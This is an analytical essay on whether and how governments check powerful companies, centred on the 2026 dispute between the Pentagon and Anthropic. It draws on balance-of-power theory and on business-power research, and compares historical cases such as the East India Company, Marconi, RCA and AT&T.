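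Ideology does not explain the positions of some important politicians. Churchill was one of the fiercest anti-communists in British politics but still called for an alliance with the Soviet Union. Louis Barthou, the foreign minister who sought a Soviet alliance for France in 1934, was a conservative. When the French left took power in 1936, it failed to turn the Franco-Soviet pact into a working military alliance. Ideology seems to have influenced whether most politicians feared Germany or the Soviet Union more, but a sufficiently alarming military threat could override it.

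The two explanations can also work together. Haas's later article, *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?* (2021), gives weight to how vulnerable a country is to ideological change at home. A government confident of its citizens' loyalty can risk allying with a state whose principles it detests, but one that fears revolution, as France's had reason to in the 1930s, may not be able to.

### Does an outside threat unite a divided country?

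Arthur Stein reviewed research on conflict and unity in *Conflict and Cohesion* (1976) and found that outside conflict increases a group's unity only under certain conditions. The group must already have some cohesion, the threat must affect all its members, and they must believe that acting together will help. Underbalancing can therefore persist as a threat grows, because the threat does not reliably remove the divisions that prevented a response.

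When Germany declared war in August 1914, French Socialists and Catholics who had opposed each other for decades supported the same government in what the French called the sacred union. In the 1930s, the growing threat from Germany deepened France's divisions because the left and the right disagreed about which foreign power to fear. One difference is that Germany had already attacked in 1914, while in 1936 people could still dispute whether it would.

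Borges and colleagues argue that a state may need a "seismic event", a major incident involving the use or possible use of force, before its leaders reconsider their defence policy. Russian tax revenue rose from 9.2% of national output in 1998 to 24.5% in 2006, yet programmes to modernise the armed forces achieved little. Russia won a short war against Georgia in 2008, but its army performed poorly, and only about 10% of its equipment was modern. The government began serious reforms soon afterwards. Britain went to war with Germany only after the invasion of Poland, and Argentina joined Brazil in fighting Paraguay only after Paraguay invaded Argentina. Such a shock can end an argument about whether the danger is real, but it may come after the best time to act.

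Taiwan has for decades faced a steadily growing threat from China that has not yet become an attack. *Threats, Alliances, and Electorates*, a study from Stanford University, covers twenty years in which China's defence budget grew at double-digit rates while Taiwan's shrank. It finds that for most of that time Taiwan's leaders did not bargain with China, build up their own forces or seek allies. Taiwan's 2024 elections produced a president whose opponents control the legislature. When the government sought an extra $40 billion for defence, the legislature approved $12 billion, according to RealClearWorld's *Taiwan's Defense Budget Dilemma* (2026).

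A commentary from the Lowy Institute (2026), an Australian research organisation, calls this political deadlock Taiwan's most immediate strategic problem, which is close to Schweller's view. RealClearWorld describes a real disagreement about policy: some Taiwanese would rather reach an accommodation with China than prepare to fight it. Taiwan's politicians may also expect the United States to defend the island however little they spend, which would make part of the shortfall buck-passing. The budget vote is consistent with all three explanations.

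## Does a theory about rival states apply to a company under a government's own law?

Balance-of-power theory assumes anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states, but a company has a government above it. In 1936 France could have forced Germany out of the Rhineland only by mobilising its army, whereas the US government can demand a company's records, fine it or arrest its executives with a handful of officials. A company has no army or territory. Its data centres stand on land that a state polices, it pays taxes, and it relies on courts to enforce its contracts and protect its property.

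A government should therefore find a domestic company much easier to check than a foreign rival. It can act early, because it can order the company to disclose what it is building, and with few resources, because it needs no conscripts or allies. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) thought that a state and a company might one day race each other in AI, but that such a race was unlikely to lead directly to armed conflict. They also pointed out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had a yearly revenue of $183 billion, which would have placed it 54th among countries ranked by output. That comparison overstates the company's size, because revenue includes money passed on to suppliers, which national output excludes.

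A state's legal authority is of limited use if officials do not know what to forbid. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) cites American export controls on advanced chips as evidence that Washington can still restrict the computing power frontier models need. But it also observes that private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that a state may keep its formal authority but lack the technical skill to check the systems its hospitals, schools and police use.

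The company also has an advantage that Germany lacked, because a government may need its models, investment and experts, whereas France did not need German goods to defend itself. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large state can make smaller trading partners dependent on it and then exploit that dependence, an idea that *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies to the supply of chips and minerals. A company whose models run a ministry's work could gain similar power over the ministry. The company also depends on the government, since it needs chips, electricity and the protection of the law. How much either side can demand depends on which could replace the other sooner.

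### Why governments defer to business

The structural power of business is the influence a company has, even without lobbying, because the state needs what it supplies. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the idea its best-known form in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Many of his colleagues had treated corporations as one kind of interest group, like unions and churches. The New York Review of Books agreed with him in its review that these groups are not equal.

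In a market economy, private owners decide how much to invest, where to build and how many people to employ. Officials can tax or forbid what owners do, but cannot easily order them to invest, and voters blame officials for unemployment. Suppose a minister is considering a rule that would be costly for an industry. Owners who expect lower profits will cancel projects, jobs will disappear, and the minister's party will lose votes. The owners need not coordinate or intend a threat. A minister who foresees this may drop the rule before anyone lobbies against it. Lindblom later called the owners' reaction the "punishing recoil", as Culpepper and Thelen recount in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020).

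David Vogel, another political scientist, objected in 1987 that business does not always get what it wants, which is hard to explain if governments depend on it so heavily. Later scholars answered that governments and companies depend on each other, and that the balance between them varies by country, period and firm. This is more realistic, but because mutual dependence can explain any defeat, it makes the idea as hard to refute as balance-of-power theory became. Structural power is also hard to observe, because a minister who drops a proposal may leave no record of it.

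For an AI company, the loss that officials fear might be a cancelled data centre, a research team that moves abroad or a model that public agencies can no longer use. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, described how such a loss could follow from the Pentagon's move to exclude Anthropic in early 2026, in his Hyperdimensional essay *Clawed*. He expected investors to demand a higher return from every American AI company, because any of them might now be treated the same way, and the industry to build less as a result. This would happen without any action by Anthropic. But structural power restrains officials only if they foresee the damage and care about it, and the Pentagon had gone ahead anyway.

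### Users as defenders, and the advantage of being ignored

Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argue that some technology companies have a further source of influence, which they call platform power. In their account, politicians treat Google and Facebook carefully because millions of people have built these services into their daily lives and would blame whoever took them away. The threat of lost jobs cannot explain this caution, since the companies employ relatively few people and nobody expects them to stop investing in their own services if regulation goes against them. Users of a popular platform tend to side with the company against the state, whereas electricity customers, few of whom like the supplier they depend on, want the state to keep prices down.

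Companies can mobilise this support. When Australia proposed to make platforms pay for news, Google used its own services to lobby Australians against the law, according to Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*. Public trust also helps companies. Culpepper and Thelen cite a 2018 survey in which 56% of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, even if this limited freedom of information, while only 39% wanted the government to do so.

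The alliance breaks when users discover that their interests differ from the company's, or when an event makes them think as citizens instead of customers. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies had been collecting data through the large platforms. The European Parliament was then working on a privacy law that had attracted heavy lobbying but little public interest. The revelations made privacy a public issue and helped produce a much stricter law.

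I doubt that platform power gives a leading AI company as much protection as it gives Google. A person who loses access to Claude can switch to ChatGPT within a minute. Users might well defend AI in general against a ban, but they have less reason to defend one supplier that the government has singled out. This would change if the leader's system could do important things that no other system could.

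Culpepper's earlier work concerns what companies can achieve when the public pays little attention. Culpepper (2010) sums up the finding in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* as "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience is how much the public cares about an issue. On a dull technical question, officials rely on the industry's experts, journalists do not learn the details, and politicians see no votes in opposing the companies. A scandal changes all three at once. *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of Culpepper's research, gives the example of accounting firms, whose conflicts of interest received little attention until the energy company Enron collapsed.

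Attention does not always produce regulation, however. Culpepper and Taeku Lee have since surveyed nearly 70,000 people in research covering six countries, and they discuss the results with Grossmann in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026). In their experiments, reading real news stories about corporate scandals generally made people more supportive of regulating companies. But after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, Americans who relied on right-leaning media mostly blamed its founder's dishonesty, while those who relied on left-leaning media blamed weak regulation. Members of both parties thought the founder was guilty of fraud, but they did not agree that the law should change.

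Like cryptocurrency, AI is hard for most voters to judge, so they rely on their party or newspaper to explain it. Culpepper and Lee think corporate scandals can unite people because most companies aren't associated with a party. Anthropic may be an exception. In *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, published on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith describes the company as more associated with the left than its competitors are. He expects liberals and conservatives to take opposite sides in its dispute with the government.

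### Thompson's prediction

In March 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that a government should be expected to act against a leading AI company. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had responded by announcing a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier's products from government contracts on security grounds. Thompson focused less on the contract than on what the dispute implied about the future.

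Thompson argues that international law has little effect on powerful states because no body above them can enforce it, so what a state can do depends on its ability to coerce others. Thompson also argues that a few technologies change that ability. The United States could bomb Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but could not safely do the same to North Korea, which had them. The argument then draws on Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is as important as that comparison implies, or soon will be, then a company that builds the best AI is building a power base that might rival the US military.

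Thompson concludes that the US government will not tolerate an "independent power structure" that claims a veto over how the state uses such a technology. In his view, the government will destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company accepts a subordinate position and leaves those decisions to Congress and the president.

Thompson grants that current models do not rival the US military, so the argument is about future AI. In an interview with TBPN, a technology talk show, Thompson said that the essay was a prediction, not an endorsement of the government's conduct, and should have made this clearer. Critics had some reason to misread it, because Thompson also states a preference in the essay for elected officials over "a San Francisco executive". A prediction can be right even if the behaviour it predicts is wrong, and only the prediction is relevant to how governments will act.

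The interview also explains why the government is dealing with a private company. The US government built the first nuclear weapons itself, so it never had to take them from anyone. Thompson estimates government technology contracts at single-digit billions of dollars, while the AI industry spends hundreds of billions a year on data centres and equipment. Only a company that sells to everyone can recover such costs, so the technology starts as private property and the government is one of many customers.

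Smith supports Thompson's conclusion with an older idea, that a state must have a monopoly on force to govern. Americans may own guns, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. Someone with a single nuclear bomb could not defeat the US military, but could threaten to destroy any city, and the military could not prevent it. Smith argues that if AI becomes as powerful as its makers expect, no government can be expected to leave it in private hands.

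The comparison with North Korea has a weakness that affects both versions of the argument. North Korea is hard to coerce because it already has its weapons and lies outside American jurisdiction. Anthropic's chips, staff and power supply are mostly within reach of the police or of friendly governments, so the company is currently too weak to be a rival. Thompson can reply that this is the reason to act now, while acting is still easy. But that is an argument for prevention, and its force depends on whether officials believe a forecast. Birchtree's *What are you going to do, stop me?* makes this objection, calling it a stretch to rank language models above nuclear weapons in importance. METR's later estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic makes the forecast easier to believe than it was in March, but it does not show that any company will come to rival an army.

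Tanks are also of little use to anyone except an army, so the public loses almost nothing when private tanks are banned. Smith recognises that AI agents are more widely useful, and compares them to cars, which people can use to kill but which a modern economy needs. A government that destroyed its leading AI company would remove the threat but also lose the medical research and the software.

### Replies to Thompson

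Wiblin, in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, replies that refusing to sell something to a government is different from holding power over it. Democracy requires that elected leaders decide how to defend the country, but not that every citizen supply whatever those leaders ask for on whatever terms they set. Ball notes that arms contracts routinely limit what the military may do. For example, a telecommunications supplier may bar the use of its system in certain countries, and a manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions.

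Ball also concedes that a warranty that lapses above a certain altitude differs from a ban on mass surveillance. The warranty reflects what the aircraft can do, while the ban reflects what the supplier thinks the government should do. Ball thinks the military should probably refuse terms of the second kind. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, goes further, arguing that even a rule as plain as "do not target civilians" requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, and that a supplier that enforces the rule gains a say in that decision.

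I think whether a refusal amounts to a veto depends on what else the government can buy. If another company offers a model nearly as good, the first company has only declined some business. If the first company's model is a year ahead and the army has built its operations around it, a refusal may decide whether an operation takes place. The same contract clause could be harmless one year and a serious constraint on the state a few years later, even if the company's intentions don't change. In February 2026 the case was much closer to declined business than to a veto, because OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day the government announced its break with Anthropic.

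Another reply is that law limits what a government may do to a company. Ball argues that the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and written purchasing rules that forbade such terms in classified work. These steps would have protected the military from unwelcome restrictions and left Anthropic free to sell to everyone else. Thompson accepts that Hegseth's first announcement, which told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic, went beyond what the law allowed. But Thompson argues that laws rest on force, and that a government that feels sufficiently threatened will change or ignore them.

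That may be true in an extreme case, but it leaves out how much legal limits affect an ordinary one. A court can suspend an order, and officials who expect to lose in court may choose a milder measure. Congress can remove a limit by passing a new law, but that takes time and a majority. Thompson's choice between submission and destruction also omits many intermediate outcomes, including disclosure rules, several competing suppliers and public ownership of part of a company.

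The objection most relevant to Schweller's theory is that Thompson's argument treats "the US government" as a single actor with one aim. Gruber (2026) reads the essay as a case against rule by corporations, but also remarks that Congress was absent throughout. Birchtree argues more sharply that Congress had passed no law on military uses of AI, so "any lawful use" meant almost anything, and that the demand came from the executive branch alone. Policy can also change with the president. *Architecture Without an Architect* notes that the Trump administration declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation on advanced chips inherited from President Biden.

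The officials may not have shared Thompson's premise. According to Ball, the administration believed in March that AI progress had begun to level off in the summer of 2025. A government with that belief would have no reason to fear a private company as a future military rival. Wiblin argues that a government with such a fear would deal with the whole industry, since OpenAI's looser contract terms would not make its models less powerful. It would also try to prevent theft of the technology, propose laws to Congress, and keep AI researchers on its side. Wiblin found none of this and concluded that the government was punishing one company over a contract.

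### From Schweller's variables to signs of balancing

A government balances against a company if it acts to offset the company's power. It may train its own models or hire people who can test models built by others. It may strengthen the company's competitors, for instance by dividing contracts among them. It may also weaken the company directly by law, which states can seldom do to each other. Measures that only secure better terms of use or keep products away from criminals do not count as balancing, even if they cost the company money.

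Inaction is underbalancing only when the danger is real. While several companies trade the lead every few weeks, a government may be right to let them check one another. Its inaction becomes underbalancing if it has evidence that one company has a lead its rivals are not closing, and if that company will not accept ordinary legal limits on how it uses that lead.

A researcher then needs evidence for each of Schweller's four variables that doesn't depend on whether the government acted. Most of it can come from votes, polls, budgets, speeches and internal documents.

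| Variable | Signs that favour a response | Signs that hinder one |
|---|---|---|
| Elite consensus | The White House, Congress and the security agencies describe the same danger and propose compatible remedies | Some officials call the company a threat while others call it indispensable or see no danger |
| Elite cohesion | Leaders' views of the company do not follow party lines | Leaders treat the company as a political friend or enemy, or fear that their opponents would abuse any new power over it |
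| Social cohesion | Voters of different parties want similar rules and trust a public body to apply them | Voters judge the company by party, or trust it more than they trust the government |
| Government vulnerability | Leaders are secure enough to accept lost investment or the loss of a popular product | Leaders face a close election or depend on the industry for growth and donations |

The two variables in the lower half of the table probably matter less here than in Schweller's cases. France needed taxpayers and soldiers to resist Germany, while restricting a company may need only a signed order. Division usually prevents a country from raising a large army, but a faction that controls one department can still do a company great harm. Division may therefore lead to harsh and inconsistent action as well as inaction, and a government may overreact to a company that poses little danger while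 ignoring another that poses more.

A policy driven by fear of private power would apply to every company near the frontier, become stricter as a company's lead grew, and continue after a company accepted the government's contract terms. A government that punishes only the company that refused its terms, and stops when that company gives in, wanted to use the technology.

If divisions among leaders weaken the response, we would expect most measures to come from the executive alone, agencies to contradict one another, and a new administration to reverse much of what it inherits. If a divided Congress passed a lasting law to limit companies' power without a major incident to prompt it, that would count against this prediction.

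Culpepper's research implies that public attention will lead to stricter rules when both parties explain the problem in the same way, and to deadlock when they do not. Companies should get their way most often on technical questions that few voters follow, such as how a government tests models or who may see the results.

Thompson's argument implies that a government would press a company harder as its lead grows, because the company's veto would matter more. Lindblom's implies that officials would treat the company more gently, because they would lose more by driving it away. If a government excluded its most capable supplier and accepted worse tools for years, that would be evidence for Thompson. If it attacked a company while substitutes were easy to find, then made exceptions once it needed that company's models, Lindblom's idea of structural power would be the better explanation.

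## How did states respond to the East India Company and to Marconi's hold on radio?

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade in the Indian Ocean. It went on to collect taxes, fight wars and rule most of India while still belonging to its shareholders in London. Historians call such a body a company-state, meaning a trading company that also has powers of government, such as making laws, minting money and raising troops. *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), by Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman, compares company-states around the world and argues that European rulers created them because they wanted distant trade and territory but had limited means of their own.

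For its first 150 years the East India Company rarely had more than a thousand soldiers, and Indian rulers generally refused to let it build forts. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal, one of India's richest provinces, at the Battle of Plassey. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect Bengal's land revenue. Robert Clive, who negotiated the grant, expected a clear profit of about £1.65 million a year, when the British government's entire annual income was a little over £10 million. By 1815, according to Colley, the company had an army of a quarter of a million men. By the 1850s it collected about £30 million a year, mostly from Indian taxpayers.

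### Parliament's slow advance

British politicians wanted a share of Bengal's money before they wanted to govern Bengal. In 1767 the East India Company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, in effect so that the government would leave its new Bengal revenue alone. Weakening the company would then have reduced the government's income. Many MPs would also have lost money, since historians estimate that nearly a quarter of them owned company stock around 1770.

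The profits never matched Clive's forecast. The company paid high dividends while its military costs rose, and a famine in 1769–70 killed at least a million people in Bengal. After a banking crisis in London in 1772, the company could not pay its debts and asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and imposed conditions through the Regulating Act. The act put a governor-general, with a council of four, at the head of the company's government in India, and required the directors to show ministers their letters from India about revenue and military affairs.

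The new arrangement worked badly. Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, had one vote in five, and three councillors sent from Britain outvoted him for two years. Officials in London could not settle the quarrel quickly, because a letter took about six months to reach India. By 1783 wars against Indian states had left the company short of money again, and two parliamentary committees had reported on misconduct by its officials. The MP Edmund Burke called the company "a state in disguise of a merchant". Colley points out that Burke thought the company was governing India disgracefully but did not object to empire itself.

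Charles James Fox, a leader of the government, proposed replacing the company's directors with seven commissioners named by Parliament. The commissioners, all political allies of Fox, would also have controlled appointments in India, where officials could make fortunes. The Commons passed the bill by two to one. Opponents said Fox was seizing the company's jobs to keep his party in office, and George III let the Lords know he would regard anyone who voted for the bill as an enemy. The Lords rejected it and the king dismissed the government. Few politicians still defended the company's record, but there was no agreement on who should have its power. Schweller's theory predicts this kind of failure when leaders fear what their rivals would do with a new power.

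The next prime minister, William Pitt, passed a milder law, the India Act of 1784, within a year. Under the Act, a Board of Control made up of ministers and other royal advisers could read and rewrite the directors' orders on war, revenue and government. The directors kept their trade and their power to appoint officials, so no party gained the control over appointments that had made Fox's bill so alarming. The company supported Pitt in that year's general election and accepted the new supervision.

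The 1784 Act also declared that conquest in India was against the nation's wishes. The company made most of its conquests after then, largely under governors-general backed by ministers. Supervision gave the government more say over how the company used its army but did not make the army smaller.

Parliament took away the East India Company's trade in stages. The company's charter came up for renewal every twenty years, so MPs had to decide its future even when there was no scandal. Before the 1813 renewal, Napoleon's blockade had closed much of Europe to British exporters, and merchants in Liverpool, Glasgow and other ports petitioned for access to India. Parliament ended the company's monopoly there, except in tea. In 1833 it ended the monopoly of trade with China and made the company stop trading. Shareholders had little reason to fight this, because Parliament guaranteed them a dividend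 of 10.5%, about £630,000 a year, out of Indian taxes. The company continued to govern India on Britain's behalf.

In May 1857 Indian soldiers in the company's army mutinied at Meerut, and the revolt spread across northern India. By one rough estimate, 800,000 Indians died in the revolt and in the famines and epidemics that followed. In August 1858 Parliament transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown. The company's directors had protested, in a petition drafted by their employee John Stuart Mill, that ministers had held the final say over India since 1784 and so shared the blame. Their point was fair, and the ministers' existing control also explains why the takeover changed less than it might have. The directors chose seven of the fifteen members of the council that advised the new minister for India. The company formally existed until 1874, when the government bought out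 its shareholders.

### Why states took back the use of force

Janice Thomson's *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994) treats companies like the East India Company as part of a wider practice of private violence. According to a review of the book, Laboratorium's *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005), states accepted mercenaries, pirates and merchant companies as a normal part of international life for six centuries. The state became the sole legitimate user of force abroad only around 1900. Private violence had suited rulers because it was cheap and they could disown it when it went wrong. The blog Posthegemony (2006) describes it as a puzzle that states would end a practice that brought them so many benefits.

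Thomson argues that private violence had consequences that rulers did not intend and could not control. In 1623, officials of the Dutch East India Company on the island of Ambon tortured and beheaded agents of its English rival, although England and the Netherlands were allies. England was still demanding compensation in 1654, when the two countries made peace after a war. According to a Dutch company official quoted by Colley, the directors in Europe could decide what they liked, but "we do things here as we best understand".

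Phillips and Sharman give more weight to the growing strength of states. As wars became larger and more expensive, governments built up their own armies, navies and civil services, and grew impatient with companies that claimed separate authority. Attitudes toward companies changed too. When a former vice-admiral took charge of Germany's New Guinea Company in the late nineteenth century, German naval officers refused to salute him because he now worked for a private firm.

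The events of 1858 fit Thomson's explanation better. Britain had been a strong state for decades but abolished the company only after a disaster. Afterwards the Crown governed India largely with the officials and soldiers it had inherited from the company. The slow tightening of control between 1784 and 1833 is closer to what Phillips and Sharman describe.

### Marconi's closed network

Guglielmo Marconi's company controlled a radio network that ships needed, though unlike the East India Company it had no soldiers or territory. Founded in London in 1897, it built radio stations on coasts around the world so that ships could exchange telegrams with the shore. It did not let its stations take ordinary messages from ships that used another maker's equipment. This made a rival's equipment much less useful to a shipowner, however well it worked, as Howeth (1963) explains in *The Origins of Regulation*,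 part of a history of radio in the US Navy.

Suppose a Marconi set can reach forty shore stations and a cheaper rival set can reach five. A shipping line will probably pay for the Marconi set even if the rival's is technically better. The extra business helps Marconi build more stations, which gives the next shipping line even more reason to choose Marconi.

Marconi's company argued that its rivals were infringing its patents and had no right to use stations it had built at great expense. Most of the Marconi companies lost money for almost a decade. The company made an exception for emergencies, though its operators had to judge whether a distress call was genuine. Some customers stayed away, including the US Navy, which rejected the company's terms and waited two years for better equipment, according to Howeth's *The Unhurried Search for Radio Equipment*.

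In early 1902 a Marconi station refused a message from the *Deutschland*, a liner carrying the German emperor's brother home from the United States. Howeth places the station at Nantucket, off Massachusetts. *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* (1903), by John Waterbury, a US delegate to the talks that followed, places it near the Isle of Wight. Both attribute the refusal to the ship's German equipment. The emperor responded by calling an international conference.

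Germany had motives beyond the insult. British firms dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and German manufacturers wanted to sell their own radios. Opposition to Marconi was therefore partly opposition to Britain, so it is hard to tell how strongly the same governments would have reacted to a company from a weaker country.

### The Berlin conferences

When eight powers met in Berlin in August 1903, Germany proposed that shore stations accept messages from any ship, whatever equipment it carried. Waterbury records that France, Austria, Hungary, Russia and the United States supported the proposal. Italy, which had a fourteen-year contract with Marconi, opposed it and wanted compensation for the company if it passed. Britain also declined to support it, saying the government's authority over telegraphs ended three miles from the coast. The conference could only make recommendations,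 so Marconi's policy continued.

Twenty-seven countries attended the second conference, in October 1906. Marconi's defenders claimed that different radio systems could not work together reliably. The American delegation answered that the US Navy was already using eight systems at once, as its head reported in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (1906). The delegates adopted the German rule for messages between ship and shore. To keep Britain in the agreement, they let a government exempt particular stations if it opened others in the same area that would serve everyone.

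The Americans also wanted ships to exchange messages with one another whatever radio equipment they carried. Britain's chief delegate promised to fight the Americans "tooth and nail", and the conference moved the proposed rule into a separate agreement. The text published by the US Navy Department shows that Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not join this agreement.

The British government was already free to compromise. The MP Carlyon Bellairs pointed out that a 1904 agreement required Marconi to accept any arrangement the government made with foreign powers (Hansard, 1906). Other MPs saw the company as a national asset. Sir Edward Sassoon argued that Britain had the best radio system in the world and should not give up its advantage to help competitors. Major Seely said that if MPs disliked the monopoly, they should buy the company. In July 1907, Stephen Gwynn told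 the Commons that the treaty's only purpose was to break up Marconi's business (Hansard, 1907).

A parliamentary committee nevertheless recommended ratifying the treaty, over the objections of a large minority. It argued partly that Britain would lose influence at future conferences if it rejected a treaty its own delegates had signed, according to a copy held at the National Library of New Zealand. The government ratified the treaty, which took effect in July 1908.

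The United States had campaigned hardest for open communication but took longer to join the treaty. John Griggs, a former US attorney general who ran Marconi's American subsidiary, told senators that the treaty would take the company's property for the benefit of its competitors. In *Renewed Efforts to Establish Control*, Howeth describes Republican senators who did not want to annoy business further in an election year, after President Theodore Roosevelt's antitrust cases. They left the treaty in committee while the Navy watched how the radio companies behaved. The Senate approved it only in April 1912, days before the *Titanic* sank. When governments met again in London that summer, nobody opposed requiring companies to exchange messages with each other, and Marconi announced that it had ended its policy of refusing to do so.

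### How the US Navy helped to create RCA

The Berlin rules opened Marconi's network to rival equipment, but the company still owned the leading American radio business. During the First World War, the US Navy took control of the country's commercial stations. After the war, British Marconi tried to buy exclusive use of the Alexanderson alternator, a powerful General Electric transmitter that could send messages across the Atlantic. It offered about $3 million for 24 complete transmitters, and later another $1 million towards development costs.

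Josephus Daniels, the navy secretary, wanted the government to own radio but could not persuade Congress. Howeth recounts in *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* that two naval officers, William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, instead met General Electric's directors in New York in April 1919 and warned them that the sale would give Britain control of world communications. The directors voted to stop negotiating.

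Bullard also told Owen Young, a General Electric director, that President Woodrow Wilson personally wanted an American radio company. Wilson's role received no public scrutiny until 1929, when he and Bullard were both dead. The evidence for it comes largely from what Young and the president's doctor later recalled. Howeth, a retired naval captain, accepts their account, but the Navy's role is better documented than Wilson's.

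General Electric had spent more than $1 million developing the alternator and now had no buyer. Naval officers suggested that it start its own communications company, and helped to draft an agreement under which the Navy would urge Congress to grant a monopoly. Daniels refused to approve the agreement without consulting Congress, so General Electric went ahead without it. It bought British Marconi's shares in the American subsidiary from directors who feared that Congress might ban foreign control of radio stations anyway. The new company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), was formed on 17 October 1919 and took over the subsidiary's stations, patents and staff, for whom only the company name on their pay checks changed.

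RCA's rules kept it under American control. Every director had to be a US citizen, foreigners could vote no more than 20% of the shares, and Bullard attended board meetings for the government. But Howeth describes RCA's position in long-distance radio as a "virtual U.S. monopoly". The Navy had replaced a British-controlled company with an American one but had done little to limit its owners' power.

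The Navy soon ran into the same trouble as Marconi's customers. In 1920 RCA refused to sell vacuum tubes, an essential radio component, to competing operators or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service. Hooper complained that RCA's staff were trying to dictate what equipment the Navy should have. In June 1921 he still thought a monopoly necessary, but that December he told a senator that "monopoly is a very bad thing".

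By then the Navy was supporting a competitor, the Federal Telegraph Company. The government had returned Federal's patents so that Federal could build stations in China. But Federal ran short of money, and in September 1922 it formed a joint company with RCA, which took 70% of the shares. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case in 1930, and a settlement two years later separated RCA from its large shareholders, General Electric and Westinghouse.

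### How far the two cases can be generalised

Parliament passed its first serious controls on the East India Company eight years after the Company gained Bengal's revenue, but took ninety-three years to end the Company's rule. Governments agreed on a treaty against Marconi's closed network less than five years after the *Deutschland* incident. In 1919 the transfer of Marconi's American business took about six months from the Navy's meeting with General Electric. American voters and politicians were not attached to Marconi as a national champion, the Navy already controlled the stations, and a rich domestic buyer was available. Britain, which saw both companies as its own, acted more slowly against them.

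Governments also gained leverage when a company needed something from them. The East India Company needed a loan in 1773 and new charters in 1813 and 1833. Marconi needed permission to operate its American stations after the First World War. A company's growing power did not by itself give governments leverage, since the East India Company assembled its huge army while already under government supervision. An AI company with plenty of private money and no charter to renew would give officials fewer chances to use this leverage, though it would still need electricity, land and legal protection.

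Both governments preserved what had made the company powerful. Britain kept the Indian army and administration, and the United States kept Marconi's stations and engineers. The cases fit Ben Thompson's expectation that a state will insist on controlling a technology or force it considers vital. They give less support to the idea that it will act promptly, and RCA's conduct shows that national ownership may leave much of the original problem unsolved.

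Both cases are famous because governments intervened, so they cannot show how often governments left similar companies alone. Phillips and Sharman's wider comparison helps a little. The Hudson's Bay Company had legal authority over a twelfth of the world's land until the 1860s. Politicians in London and Canada then took over because they feared that the United States would move into the territory, which had few white settlers. The Dutch East India Company had been declining for decades before it dissolved in the 1790s, and the New Guinea Company lasted only fourteen years. All these companies eventually lost their governing powers, but several were weak or failing by then, so their fate is poor evidence that a state can restrain a company at its strongest.

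The East India Company's army was also months away by sea and never threatened Parliament, and the people it ruled had no vote in Britain. Ministers could safely wait to act, which they could not have done with a private army outside London. Colley suggests that a modern company-state would not need aircraft carriers or tanks if it had the technical means to control or disable them, and gives the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei as a possible example. The Huawei example is speculative, but a company with such means could endanger its own government without governing any territory. Neither historical case shows how quickly a state would respond to that danger.

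## What happened when modern governments confronted AT&amp;T, Google, Ant Group and SpaceX?

Unlike the East India Company, AT&T, Google, Ant Group and SpaceX all operated in their home countries, where government regulators and police could easily reach them. The results still ranged from the breakup of the largest company in the United States to a presidential threat that officials found they could not carry out.

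### AT&T and the Defense Department

By the early twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and the companies it owned were known as the Bell System. They included many of America's local telephone companies, the main long-distance lines and the equipment maker Western Electric. In July 1913 the Justice Department sued AT&T over its takeover of a long-distance rival in the Pacific Northwest. Five months later Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice-president, wrote to the attorney general offering to sell the company's stake in Western Union, the leading telegraph company, let independent telephone companies use AT&T's long-distance lines, and stop buying competitors. This settlement, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, separated the telephone and telegraph businesses but left AT&T its local monopolies. In 1921 Congress let telephone mergers resume if regulators approved.

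The government also ran the network for a year. In August 1918, during the First World War, President Wilson put the telephone lines under the Post Office, whose head, Albert Burleson, had long wanted public ownership. AT&T's managers stayed in their jobs and the government guaranteed the company's compensation. Burleson then raised long-distance rates and introduced a charge for connecting a new telephone. The experiment did little to make public ownership more popular, and the government returned the lines to the companies by August 1919.

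In January 1949 the Justice Department sued again, this time to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing manufacturers. Western Electric made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment, and Bell's local companies bought from nobody else. But the armed forces relied on Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, which had helped develop Allied radar, and AT&T ran the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1952 the Defense Department helped AT&T get the lawsuit frozen for the duration of the Korean War, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, later wrote to the attorney general that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The paper also reports that the attorney general had by then invited AT&T to suggest concessions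 that would do it no real harm.

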